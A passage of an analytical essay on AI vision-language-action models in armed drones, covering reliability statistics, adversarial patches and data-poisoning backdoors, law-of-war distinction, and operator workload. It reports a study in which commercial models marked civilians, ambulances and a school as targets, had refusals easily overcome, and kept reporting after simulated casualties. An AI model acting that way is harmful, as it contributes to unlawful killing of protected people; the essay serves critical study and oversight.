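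Some drone models do use the instruction. In *Exp2VLA* (2026), a model based on π0.5 had to fly to a coloured shape, such as a red cube, and succeeded in about 65% of trials. It still succeeded in 51.7% when the researchers swapped the colours so that the instruction named a combination it had never seen. Choosing one of the three shapes at random would have given only about 22%. A version built on a smaller model, SmolVLA, reached 46.6% with a single object but 15% with several, roughly the rate expected from random choice. This matters for small drones, which can't carry the larger model.

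These tasks are still simple. *HUGE-Bench* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested drone VLAs on short orders that require a complex flight, which are closer to "watch the road". It found significant gaps both in completing the task and in flying safely.

### How small errors add up

A VLA makes many decisions in a single flight, so even a low error rate can matter. If each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and any error ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is

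P(success) = pⁿ

If a model has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and errors are independent, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At VLA-AN's rate of about 2.5 decisions a second, 100 steps take about 40 seconds. A 90% chance of completing them all would require about 99.9% reliability per step.

The formula is too pessimistic when the model can correct its errors. If it recovers from a share r of them, only the remaining errors count, and the chance of success becomes

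P(success) = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

A model that is 99% reliable per step has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. If it can recover from nine in ten errors, its chance of completing the task rises to 90%. Many flying errors are recoverable. For example, a drone that is a metre too far left can correct its position after the next picture. However, it can't undo a collision with a cable, and it may never detect that it has chosen the wrong ridge.

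The formula can also be too optimistic, because errors aren't independent. A model trained by imitation makes more errors once it has drifted into situations its training didn't cover. Sa and colleagues note that action chunks reduce this problem because the model makes fewer decisions. Ten chunks that each succeed 99% of the time give a 90% chance of overall success, but a long chunk is less likely to be right, because by its end the drone is acting on an old image.

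In Tucker and colleagues' experiments, the drone got through the gate in 95% of trials when it computed new movements while flying, compared with 45% when it stopped after each chunk of movements to compute the next one. In both cases, the training data included synthetic flights that showed how to recover near the gate.

More frequent updates don't always help, however. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* varied how much of each chunk a robot carried out before looking again. Under five difficult changes, average success was 21.6% with the full chunk, 24.1% with half and 19.2% with an eighth. A new picture helps only if the model has learned how to respond to it. Pausing worked much better across the wider set of changes that happened during the task. It raised the success rates of four of the five models by 19 to 28 percentage points, almost back to normal, presumably because many of the disturbances passed.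 A drone could pause by hovering or circling.

### What war adds

War adds smoke, darkness, camouflage, decoys, damaged sensors and jamming, along with an enemy who looks for whatever works best against the machine. Researchers have tested some of these conditions one at a time, mostly in mild forms.

The evidence on performance in the dark is encouraging but limited. *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments* (2026) reports that a drone succeeded in 17 of 20 outdoor trials at night with only ambient light. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be between 62% and 97%. The same drone also flew around a person who suddenly entered its path.

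The closest test for smoke is occlusion, in which something blocks part of the camera's view. Occlusion was the most damaging disturbance in Chen and colleagues' study, reducing models' success rates to a third of normal on average. Real smoke also moves and lowers contrast across the whole image, so this figure is only a rough guide. *WorldVLN* (2026) acknowledges that its drone model has not yet been fully evaluated in bad weather, under strong changes in light, among moving obstacles or without GPS.

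Degraded sensor data harms some models much more than others. Chen and colleagues tested seven models with missing data about the robot arm's own position. At the strongest setting, three kept at most 7% of their normal success rate, while the other four did about as well as at the mildest setting. Motion blur, which is common on a fast drone, cut π0.5's success rate to 0.5% of normal at the strongest setting, but another model kept about 68% of its normal rate at every setting. An army could therefore gain a lot by testing several models against the faults it expects.

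Jamming can affect both navigation and the control link. *ProtoVis-Nav* (2026) tested a language-guided drone model in simulation. Errors in the drone's estimated position and heading lowered the success rate only from 50.8% to 46.4%. Camera noise lowered it to 49.5%, and inaccurate execution of commands combined with sideways drift lowered it to 47.7%. But these were modest errors in familiar environments. An enemy who spoofs satellite navigation can make the drone's position reading consistently wrong by a kilometre, which is much harder to handle than noise.

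If the model runs offboard, jamming can also delay or block its commands. In Chen and colleagues' tests, delayed commands cut success to about 48% of its normal level on average, while missing commands cut it to 70%. Delays did more harm than missing commands for all seven models, possibly because a late command can be wrong for the robot's current position, whereas a robot that misses a command may do nothing for a moment. A drone that discards late commands might therefore be safer than one that carries them out, though this would need testing in flight.

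Camouflage and decoys differ from other changes in conditions because someone designs them to deceive. Models kept 78% of their normal success rate when Chen and colleagues added an irrelevant object, but that object wasn't meant to look like the target. According to Steckler, Russian and Ukrainian forces use inflatable and plywood weapons, fake bunkers and cloaks that hide a soldier's heat. Simple tricks can also work, as when US Marines got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. China is reportedly training soldiers to exploit weaknesses in enemy algorithms.

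None of these tests includes an enemy who adapts over weeks. A weakness that appears in one test flight out of twenty may be a minor flaw in a laboratory, but enemy soldiers who discover it will exploit it every time, so the average success rate in tests is a poor guide to performance in combat.

### Misleading images and hidden triggers

An enemy can also attack the model directly with an adversarial example, an image containing a pattern that strongly changes the model's output but may look like a meaningless sticker to a person. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes small patches in the camera's view that reduced task success by up to 100%, both in simulation and with physical robots. It also covers attacks that feed false signals to the camera itself.

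The "up to 100%" figure is the worst case. Designing such a pattern is usually easier with access to the model or a similar one. An enemy can download a similar model, because many VLAs build on open-weight models, or recover parts of the model itself from a crashed drone. Distance, angle and light can weaken a pattern, but an enemy can try different patterns against many military drones and keep one that works.

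An attacker can plant a hidden trigger, or backdoor, in a model during training. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the model learns to link a particular sign with a particular action. The model behaves normally until the sign appears, so a poisoned drone model might pass every test flight and then turn away or descend when it detects a certain marking or receives a certain phrase. The attacker needs access to the training data or to a model that the developer builds on, so an army that pools recordings from allies, volunteers and companies has many sources to check.

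To defend against poisoning, developers first need records of where each recording and model came from. They can also search for unusual examples and retrain on data they trust, though neither step guarantees that a trigger is gone. To defend against misleading images, they can train the model on altered pictures or compare the camera's readings with those of another sensor, such as radar. An attacker who knows the defence can try to get around it, so test teams need people whose job is to attack the system.

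The survey also describes tools for broader testing. VLA-Risk contains 296 attack scenarios that use images or text to target objects, actions and spatial relations. VLATest automatically generates scenes with different lighting, objects and instructions, so it can find failures that a human tester wouldn't think of. Neither tool can prove that a model has no hidden trigger, because a test would reveal the trigger only if it happened to include it.

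### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose a drone completes n independent test flights without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 300 clean flights, the failure rate could still be 1 in 100. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean flights, and each failure raises the number:

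| Failures observed | Flights needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |

If each flight takes ten minutes, 3,000 flights take 500 hours. That is feasible for a military programme, but current drone VLAs fail far too often to need such a precise test. OpenFlyV2, for example, failed in 140 of 300 flights.

The calculation assumes that the flights are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand flights to the same ridge in the same sunny week mostly repeat one test. Getting the same assurance separately for day, night, smoke and snow would take 12,000 flights. Simulation can supply that many cheaply, but only for conditions that the simulator reproduces well. Statistics also can't account for an enemy who deliberately chooses the conditions. A hidden trigger could go undetected through any number of flights in which nobody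 shows the drone the sign.

### Why each update reopens the question

Test results apply only to the version of a model that was tested. In ordinary software, an engineer can often change one function and show that the rest is unaffected, but training a VLA on new data usually changes parameters that many abilities share. Improving performance on one task can therefore worsen it on another. When Yang and colleagues trained their drone model further on four kinds of manoeuvre, its performance on the others declined.

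Steckler describes the same problem in driverless cars, where researchers call it the "seesaw effect". Cars trained on crash data made such aggressive manoeuvres to avoid accidents that they crashed more often. A new camera, a compressed version of the model or a different flight controller can also change the results.

An army can't repeat 3,000 flights after every weekly update, but it could test each version with a large automated set of simulated flights and a smaller set of real flights chosen for known weaknesses, and reserve the full programme for major changes. It could also freeze the version that units use in combat, but then the drone's software would stay the same as the enemy adapted.

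This work requires testers, and Steckler warns against deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing capacity. The Pentagon lost about 8% of its civilian workforce in 2025, and lost knowledge in many specialties as a result. It has also abolished its slow formal process for defining what new equipment must do. That may speed up purchases, but testers need a clear requirement to test against. Steckler recommends minimum requirements, better test environments and more red-teaming, in which a team plays the enemy and tries to make the system fail.

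Honest reporting matters as much as the number of tests. The US Army spent about a decade pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, but some units had more reliable equipment and left the drones behind when they deployed. Steckler, who served in a squadron that won an award partly for its commitment to the project, writes that the Army still published papers praising the combination in 2024, months after announcing that it would end the programme. An unreliable VLA may stay in service if units don't report its failures.

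### What developers can say in reply

Developers have two good arguments against treating these results as conclusive about VLAs. The first is that models improve with data from the field. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* supports this. It gave π0.5 extra training on eight tasks, with ten demonstrations each, and tested the model on other tasks under changed conditions. Average success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%, and success with an obstacle in the robot's path rose from 19.8% to 96.3%.

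When the camera changed, however, a few extra examples raised success only from 8.1% to 20.8%, so some weaknesses need more than that. An army that loses many drones could learn quickly if it recovers their recordings, but field data arrive only after a failure. That is acceptable for a cheap reconnaissance drone but much harder to accept for an armed one, which may have attacked the wrong people.

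The second argument is that conventional safety software running alongside a VLA, like the layers in VLA-AN and Lee's tests, can catch the model's errors. Such software is also easier to test than the model, because engineers can state exactly what it should do.

Collisions accounted for few of the failures in the drone tests with detailed figures. OpenFlyV2 failed in 440 of 1,100 simulated flights, but only 31 flights involved a collision, so perfect collision avoidance could have prevented at most 7% of the failures. In most of the other failures, the drone flew safely but ended up in the wrong place.

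## Can such a model tell a lawful target from a civilian?

An armed drone that flies to the wrong place can kill people whom the law of war protects. The central protection is distinction, the rule that armies may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Current vision models can often tell a tank from an excavator, but there is no good evidence that they can apply this rule. Whether a target is lawful depends partly on facts that a picture doesn't show.

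### What distinction requires

Suppose the drone on the ridge is armed and ordered to destroy any military truck on the road. An ordinary truck is a civilian object, but it becomes a military objective if its use contributes effectively to military action, for example by carrying ammunition, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Its cargo can change from shells to flour within a day without changing how the truck looks from above. If its use is in doubt, the attacker has to presume that it is civilian.

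Drones can make it harder to tell soldiers from civilians. In 2023, a Ukrainian drone pilot with the callsign Lexus predicted that Russian soldiers would use civilian vehicles to avoid detection, which would put civilians at risk, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War*. If soldiers drive the same vans as civilians, a model that chooses targets by vehicle type will either miss the soldiers or kill civilians too, and more training on vehicle types can't solve this problem.

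People are harder to judge than vehicles. A soldier is normally a lawful target, even when retreating, but not after surrendering or when too badly wounded to fight. The law protects medics who do only medical work, although they may wear the same uniform as other soldiers and carry a light weapon for self-defence. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. So a uniform or a rifle is not enough to make someone a lawful target, and a person lying still in a field may be a sniper or a casualty.

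Many of the relevant details are too small to make out at a distance. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts the average range of automatic target recognition in combat at 1 km, up from 300 metres. At 1 km, a camera with a 60-degree field of view and 1,920 pixels across captures a scene about 1,150 metres wide, so each pixel covers about 60 cm. A truck is then about 12 pixels long and a standing person 3 pixels high. Zooming in to a 10-degree view makes the person 20 pixels high, but a medic's armband is still only about one pixel wide. The drone can fly closer to capture more detail, but if a soldier drops a rifle and raises both hands during the final approach, a terminal-guidance tracker would not react.

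People can also fake signs of protection, such as raised hands or a red cross. The law forbids perfidy, which includes pretending to surrender in order to attack. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* explains that this ban preserves soldiers' confidence in such signs, and that it becomes harder to apply when machines interpret them. If a model ignores raised hands, nobody can surrender to the drone, but if it spares every vehicle with a red cross, the enemy has a reason to paint red crosses on its military trucks.

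A pattern on an armoured vehicle could make a model classify it as an ambulance, even though any person would still see an armoured vehicle. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* examines how the rules on distinction and precautions apply to such countermeasures, and considers the duties of both the side that uses the AI and the side that tries to deceive it.

### A test on tanks and trucks

*Synthesizing the Kill Chain* (Barkley, George and Barati Farimani, 2026) tested models small enough to run on a drone. The test used 55 ten-second clips recorded in the video game Battlefield 6 from the viewpoint of an FPV drone. An object detector searched each clip for tanks, and the software passed the frame with the most confident detection to a VLM for checking. The detector also flagged wrecks, trucks and excavators, so the VLM had errors to correct.

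The team compared four open-weight VLMs, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, on three tasks. The models had to reject vehicles that weren't tanks, tell working vehicles from destroyed ones, and tell tanks from infantry fighting vehicles, which are lighter and carry troops. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Model | Rejecting other vehicles (15 clips) | Working or destroyed (40 clips) | Tank or infantry fighting vehicle (20 clips) |
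|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion parameters | 100 | 97.5 | 85 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 100 | 95 | 90 |
| Gemma3, 4 billion | 80 | 47.5 | 55 |
| Gemma3, 12 billion | 93.3 | 70 | 70 |

The smallest Qwen model did better than the largest Gemma model on every task, so size is a poor guide when choosing a model. The smaller Gemma model did about as well as a coin toss on the second and third tasks.

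The kind of error also matters. The larger Gemma model recognised every wreck but classified 60% of the working vehicles as destroyed, so a drone using it would often ignore a dangerous tank. The larger Qwen model made the opposite error, classifying two of the 20 wrecks as working. Attacking a wreck wastes a weapon and can kill a wounded crew or their rescuers.

In a second experiment, each model described three objects, and a fresh run of the same model chose one to attack from the descriptions alone. The correct target was always a working tank, and the other two objects were a truck and a wreck. Both Qwen models chose correctly in all five scenarios. The larger Gemma model chose correctly in only one scenario from its own descriptions, but in all five from a Qwen model's accurate descriptions, so its weakness was in perception. The smaller Gemma model chose wrongly every time even with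 accurate descriptions, and in one case invented an overturned tank. Barkley and colleagues therefore recommend testing perception and decisions separately.

The samples are very small. By the formula for clean records, five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. The models also took about 2 to 13 seconds per image, so they could check a target before an approach but could hardly do so during its last seconds.

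The test also didn't measure distinction. All the clips were chosen for their vehicles, and the instructions for the attack decision stated that every detected object was hostile. In the first task, "not a tank" was the right answer both for an army supply truck, which is usually a lawful target, and for an excavator, which is usually civilian. A model could therefore score 100% without being able to tell lawful targets from civilian vehicles. Barkley and colleagues expect that a model trained on classified military images would be reliable enough for military use. That is plausible for recognising vehicles, but to teach distinction, the images would also need reliable labels of how each vehicle was being used.

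### The Vals AI study

In November 2026, the American evaluation company Vals AI published *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, a study that did include civilians and tested much larger models. It examined whether 14 commercial models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, would help an autonomous weapon find its targets.

In the first setting, the models had to mark military targets in drone images. The researchers built a virtual battlefield set in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, armoured vehicles, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics, and placed almost 200 camera views in it. About half the models identified targets immediately when asked (Terrill, 2026, *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*).

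In *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 marked at least one target in 71% of trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 36% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 6%. These figures include lawful targets such as tanks, so they measure how often a model complied, not how often it was wrong.

Vals AI found that the models "often targeted civilians, ambulances, and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers". Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ выбирает мирных жителей для ударов* that Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes marked several protected people or vehicles in one image. "Often" is too vague to serve as an error rate, but it shows that the mistakes were not isolated.

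The second setting was a simulated survey flight. The models reported whether people were visible below, and each positive report led to a simulated strike. The simulation then gave the models an image of the aftermath, showing bodies and destruction. In one version, the models also chose where the drone would fly next.

Most of the models continued after seeing casualties. In one example, GPT-6 Astra continued through all 30 locations, although images of the aftermath followed 20 of its reports. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote in its reasoning that a scene seemed to show casualties and added, "that's fine, just report". According to Antipov, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped in one sequence only after eight strikes, whose victims included children, a surrendering soldier and people in press or aid workers' vests. In one scenario, it eventually refused to continue in about 90% of sequences.

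The question in this test was whether people were present, and the simulated weapon system treated every person as a target, so a correct answer was enough to cause a strike. The test shows that a model can detect people accurately and still contribute to unlawful attacks if the software around it does not distinguish civilians from lawful targets.

The third setting used real satellite images of Minab, Iran, taken before a US strike hit a primary school there in February 2026. The school stands beside a military complex, but a fence had separated the two for years, and the more detailed images showed children in a playground. The newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, still marked the school as a target in 22 of 32 trials (69%), while the older Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 6%.

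EconoTimes reports in *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) that three OpenAI models at first never marked the school as a military target. Their refusals were easily overcome, and they then marked it in 28% to 41% of trials. They probably avoided marking it at first at least partly because they refused the task, so the initial result is weak evidence that they recognised a school.

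Vals AI says that most of the drone scenes in its study were generated images, though some of the other material was real. It also says that it did not measure targeting accuracy, compliance with the law of war or performance in a deployed weapon, and did not ask the models to decide on strikes. The study used commercial models, which may differ from the versions companies supply to armed forces, as 24 Канал's *Это доступно каждому* (2026) points out. Anthropic and OpenAI responded that they were working on further safeguards.

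### What carries over to a VLA

Both studies tested VLMs, the part of a VLA that interprets the image, and neither tested a model that steers a drone towards what it has recognised.

A VLA will probably inherit the perceptual weaknesses of the VLM it is built on, such as an inability to tell a working tank from a wreck, unless its further training includes that task. Flight training alone may make perception slightly worse, as it did for VLA-AN. Errors may also be harder to notice, because a strict VLA may fly towards an ambulance without labelling it a tank.

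Wulff and Cangelosi also found that VLAs tend to react only weakly when an order names something that isn't there. An armed drone ordered to attack a military truck might therefore attack whatever looks most like one if there is no such truck on the road.

The refusals probably carry over much less, because they are answers in words and a VLA that outputs only movement has no obvious way to give them. Weapon developers would also tend to remove them, because a drone that refuses to identify any target is useless for attacks. The important question for a military VLA is which objects it selects when it complies, and a refusal rate doesn't measure that.

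The researchers acknowledge that the large models in the Vals AI study are not yet practical for aiming a drone's weapon in real time. They worry more that someone could use such a model to label large amounts of battlefield footage and train a small targeting model on the labels. If the large model marked surrendering soldiers as targets, the small one would learn to do the same. A developer could reduce this risk by asking trained people to check the labels, especially for rare cases like surrender.

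### Why 95% accuracy can mean mostly false alarms

Even an accurate classifier raises many false alarms when few of the objects it classifies are military. Suppose a drone's model classifies 1,000 objects, of which 10 are military, with 95% accuracy on both military and civilian objects. On average, it flags 9.5 of the 10 military objects and 49.5 (5%) of the 990 civilian ones. About five out of six of the 59 flagged objects are therefore civilian.

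The general formula is

share of flags that are correct = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

where b is the base rate (the share of objects that are military), s is the share of military objects that the model flags, and f is the share of civilian objects that it flags. In the example, b is 0.01, s is 0.95 and f is 0.05. The same model does much better where military objects are common:

| Military objects among 1,000 | Military objects flagged | Civilian objects flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
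|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 49.95 | 2% |

A model that did well in a test with equal numbers of tanks and civilian cars could be wrong most of the time when it reports a tank on a road near a town, because civilian cars far outnumber tanks there. An army has to estimate the proportion of tanks for each place and time, and that proportion may change within hours when civilians flee or return.

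If 1 in 100 objects is a target, 95% of the model's flags can be correct only if it wrongly flags no more than about 1 in 2,000 civilian objects. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing it on about 6,000 varied civilian objects without a false alarm. Barkley and colleagues had 15 clips without a tank. A perfect score on those clips is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 18%, or about 180 false alarms among the 990 civilian objects in every 1,000.

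A second classifier can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. If it is also right 95% of the time, about nine military objects and two or three civilian ones remain flagged, and 78% of the flags are correct. But two models that look at the same blurry picture are likely to make the same mistakes. Another angle or a different kind of sensor would be more useful, although neither would reveal what is inside a closed lorry.

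### Could machines be more discriminating than soldiers?

Soldiers also make serious mistakes, so a machine could reduce harm to civilians without being perfect. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center says it is plausible that AI will make misidentification and unintended harm less common.

Machines don't shoot out of fear, anger or exhaustion. CSIS reports that automatic recognition in Ukraine eases the burden on operators who are tired, stressed or less skilled, and that the software can detect some decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye. A drone can also hold fire until it has a better view, because waiting risks only a machine, whereas a soldier who hesitates may die.

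This is a good argument for helping tired operators recognize targets, but a weaker one for letting the machine choose them, because a machine without fear or fatigue can still be wrong. Its mistakes may also be more systematic. If one exhausted soldier mistakes a farmer's tool for a rifle, the soldier at the next post may not, but every drone running the same model is likely to make the same mistake. And a drone waits only if its developers and commanders have set it to wait, which they may be unwilling to do when its battery is low and the target is about to escape.

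Correctly detecting a vehicle does not establish that it is a lawful target. In 2019, during a raid on the leader of Islamic State in the Syrian village of Barisha, AI from the US military's Project Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the people in it were three farm labourers on their way home. Two died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm.

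Shabibi also compared US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's arrival there in December 2017, using records from the monitoring group Airwars. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

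Much of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes, but deaths per strike also rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. This doesn't show that Maven made strikes less accurate, because the United States had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia shortly before, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. But the figures don't support the claim that AI reduced harm. A lack of local data isn't an obvious explanation either, since developers had trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, according to Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026).

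The second argument is that drones are more precise than artillery, which is often true. An unguided shell can land a hundred metres from its target, while a small drone can hit a particular vehicle with a much smaller explosion. If the alternative is shelling a village, a drone will probably kill fewer civilians.

However, precision only determines whether the weapon hits what the operator or model has selected, so a precise drone will still hit an ambulance if the ambulance is selected. Pilots can also fly drones precisely by hand or with terminal guidance, so precision is an argument for using drones, not for letting a VLA select the targets. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) adds that faster targeting on a larger scale doesn't necessarily lead to less destruction. If each strike kills half as many civilians but an army carries out three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise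 by 50%.

The third argument, that armies can confine such weapons to places without civilians, is the strongest. Confining them lowers the base rate of civilians, which improves the results even if the model stays the same. Militaries have also long used autonomous weapons in simple surroundings. Horowitz points out in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, for example, rarely has to tell a missile from anything that looks like one.

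Land is more difficult because people may stay in a village after an evacuation order, and aid workers may enter it. Even a weapon confined to a limited area needs testing. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* notes that Waymo's cars work only in carefully mapped places and still needed rigorous evaluation, which autonomous weapons haven't had. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it.

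Removing civilians also doesn't remove everyone the law protects. Wounded soldiers, medics and soldiers trying to surrender are most common where the fighting is heaviest, and the models in the Vals AI study often marked such people. On a battlefield without civilians, attacks on tanks are therefore much easier to justify than attacks on individual people.

Researchers could help settle the question by showing the same footage to trained soldiers and to a model, under the same time pressure, and counting how often each selects a protected person or misses a real threat. The footage would have to include surrender, injuries and civilian vehicles in military use, with reliable information about what was happening. Neither study provides such a comparison. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) measures how often language models choose civilian and dual-use targets in simulated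 conflicts, but it doesn't test whether they can recognise a medic through a drone's camera.

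## What does machine speed do to human supervision?

A VLA mainly shortens the time between an order and a drone's movements. The person who must approve an attack can't judge a picture any faster than before. That person may also have less time for each picture, because an operator who no longer has to fly a drone can be put in charge of several.

Helsing promised in 2025 that its VLAs would allow "faster, more reliable decisions in complex scenarios". Speed and reliability often conflict. A person who studies a blurry picture for longer usually judges it better, and so does a model that compares several frames instead of using one. Faster machines make decisions more reliable only if someone uses the time saved to check those decisions.

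### Which step gets faster?

An attack involves sensing (finding and identifying a target), planning, approval and execution. Suppose an operator orders a drone to fly to the ridge and look for a military truck, and must approve any attack. The flight times below follow from a speed of 20 m/s, and the other times are assumptions:

| Step | Waypoint autopilot | VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the route | 180 s | 5 s |
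| Flying 1 km to the ridge | 50 s | 50 s |
| Finding and identifying the truck | 20 s | 20 s |
| Approval | 30 s | 30 s |
| Flying 500 m to the truck | 25 s | 25 s |
| Total | 305 s | 130 s |

The VLA cuts the total time by more than half, almost entirely by speeding up planning. Approval still takes 30 seconds, so its share of the total rises from 10% to 23%. An army can abolish the approval by changing a rule, but it needs a faster drone to shorten the flight. Speeding up the other steps therefore makes the human check look like the main delay.

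The army could also give the operator the 175 seconds it has saved. The review could then last almost three and a half minutes, and the drone would reach the truck no later than before. This is the best case for Helsing's promise, but it depends on a commander's choice, not on the model.

A VLA may save no time over a skilled pilot who flies by hand, since the pilot already reacts to the video within a fraction of a second. But it frees the pilot to attend to other drones.

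### When seconds matter

Speed helps against incoming drones. If a defender detects an attack drone 5 km away, flying at 50 m/s, the drone will arrive in 100 seconds. An interceptor that takes off immediately at 80 m/s meets it about 3.1 km from the defended site. After a 30-second review, they meet about 2.2 km away, still a comfortable distance. But if ten drones arrive together and one operator reviews them in turn, at 30 seconds each, the operator can approve only three interceptions before the drones hit. The third would take place about 300 metres from the site.

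Interceptors usually destroy uncrewed machines, so a mistake is less likely to kill someone than a mistake in a ground attack. Steckler notes that NATO tried out Merops, an AI-powered anti-drone system, at a live-fire demonstration in Poland in November 2025.

Speed also helps when a drone loses its link shortly before reaching a target that a person has chosen. At 20 m/s, the last 200 metres take ten seconds, and a drone that waited for the link to return would probably miss. Terminal guidance can complete the attack, but without the link the operator cannot call it off if a child walks into view.

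These cases don't justify the same speed everywhere. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American campaign group ARI, accepts a serious case for autonomy in military systems but objects to extending autonomous targeting from air defence to ground operations and cities. One reason it gives is that investigators could at least reconstruct why older air-defence systems failed, which is harder with trained models.

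A simple rule shows when waiting is worthwhile:

r · H > q · V

Here, r is how much the wait reduces the probability of a wrongful attack, H is the harm such an attack would do, q is the probability that the wait loses the opportunity, and V is the military value of that opportunity. For a warehouse, q is close to zero over an hour, so even a small chance of discovering a mistake justifies the wait. For an incoming drone, q quickly approaches 1. The truck on the road lies in between. At 15 m/s, it travels 450 metres during a 30-second review, but a drone on the ridge can probably still see it.

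### One operator and ten drones

The share of an operator's time that reviews take up is

ρ = N · t / T

where N is the number of drones, t the length of a review and T the average time between one drone's requests. If ten drones each ask for one 30-second review every five minutes, ρ is 10 × 30 / 300 = 1. The operator is busy the whole time and has none left to answer the radio, rest or look twice at a difficult picture.

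In practice, even nine drones are too many, because requests don't arrive at neat intervals. If they arrive at random and every review takes exactly 30 seconds, queueing theory gives the average wait before a review begins as

W = ρ · t / (2 · (1 − ρ))

| Drones | Share of the operator's time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 15 s |
| 8 | 80% | 60 s |
| 9 | 90% | 135 s |
| 10 | 100% | keeps growing |

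The formula assumes that drones keep making new requests while old ones wait. If each drone stopped and waited for its answer, the queue couldn't grow forever, but some of the drones would be idle.

The request also goes out of date while it waits. In 135 seconds, a truck driving at 15 m/s covers 2 km and may have entered a village. The operator then has to study a new picture, which lengthens the review and the queue.

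A few harder cases can make waits much longer. Suppose one review in five takes two minutes instead of 30 seconds. The average review then takes 48 seconds, so reviews for six drones take up 96% of the operator's time. With five drones, the average wait rises from 15 seconds to two and a half minutes, because each hard case delays the easy ones behind it.

An army that wants to fly more drones can either shorten each review or hire more operators. With 20 drones per operator, a review can last at most 15 seconds, and with 30, 10 seconds. Alternatively, two people could comfortably handle ten drones, which is still far fewer people than ten pilots. Workload therefore limits how many drones one person can supervise properly, but it doesn't rule out supervising several at once.

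The army can also drop the approvals and put the operator on the loop, where the drones attack unless someone stops them. This removes the queue but makes errors easier to miss. If the operator looks at ten video feeds in turn for five seconds each, every feed is out of view for 45 seconds at a time. If a 25-second attack run started at a random moment, the operator would see none of it in 40% of cases. Alerts could direct the operator to the right feed, but only if the software detects that something is wrong.

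### How people respond to a machine's advice

An operator with enough time may still check a machine's advice badly. One reason is automation bias, and another is the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which leads people to reject good advice.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simple military task. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

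Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make operators trust it more than no knowledge would. Participants also switched more often in the harder rounds, where they were less able to check the advice.

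Switching isn't always a mistake, since the first answer may have been wrong. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, separated good switches from bad ones. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. For this comparison they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves, and only cases where the AI contradicted a participant's first answer:

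| | West Point cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The first row of percentages understates how common automation bias was because it includes cases where the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues analysed only cases with wrong advice, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. This analysis also accounted for the cadets' better performance in the practice rounds.

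Both groups rejected correct advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice. An operator who has already decided that a vehicle is a troop carrier may therefore stick to that judgment even when the model correctly identifies it as an ambulance.

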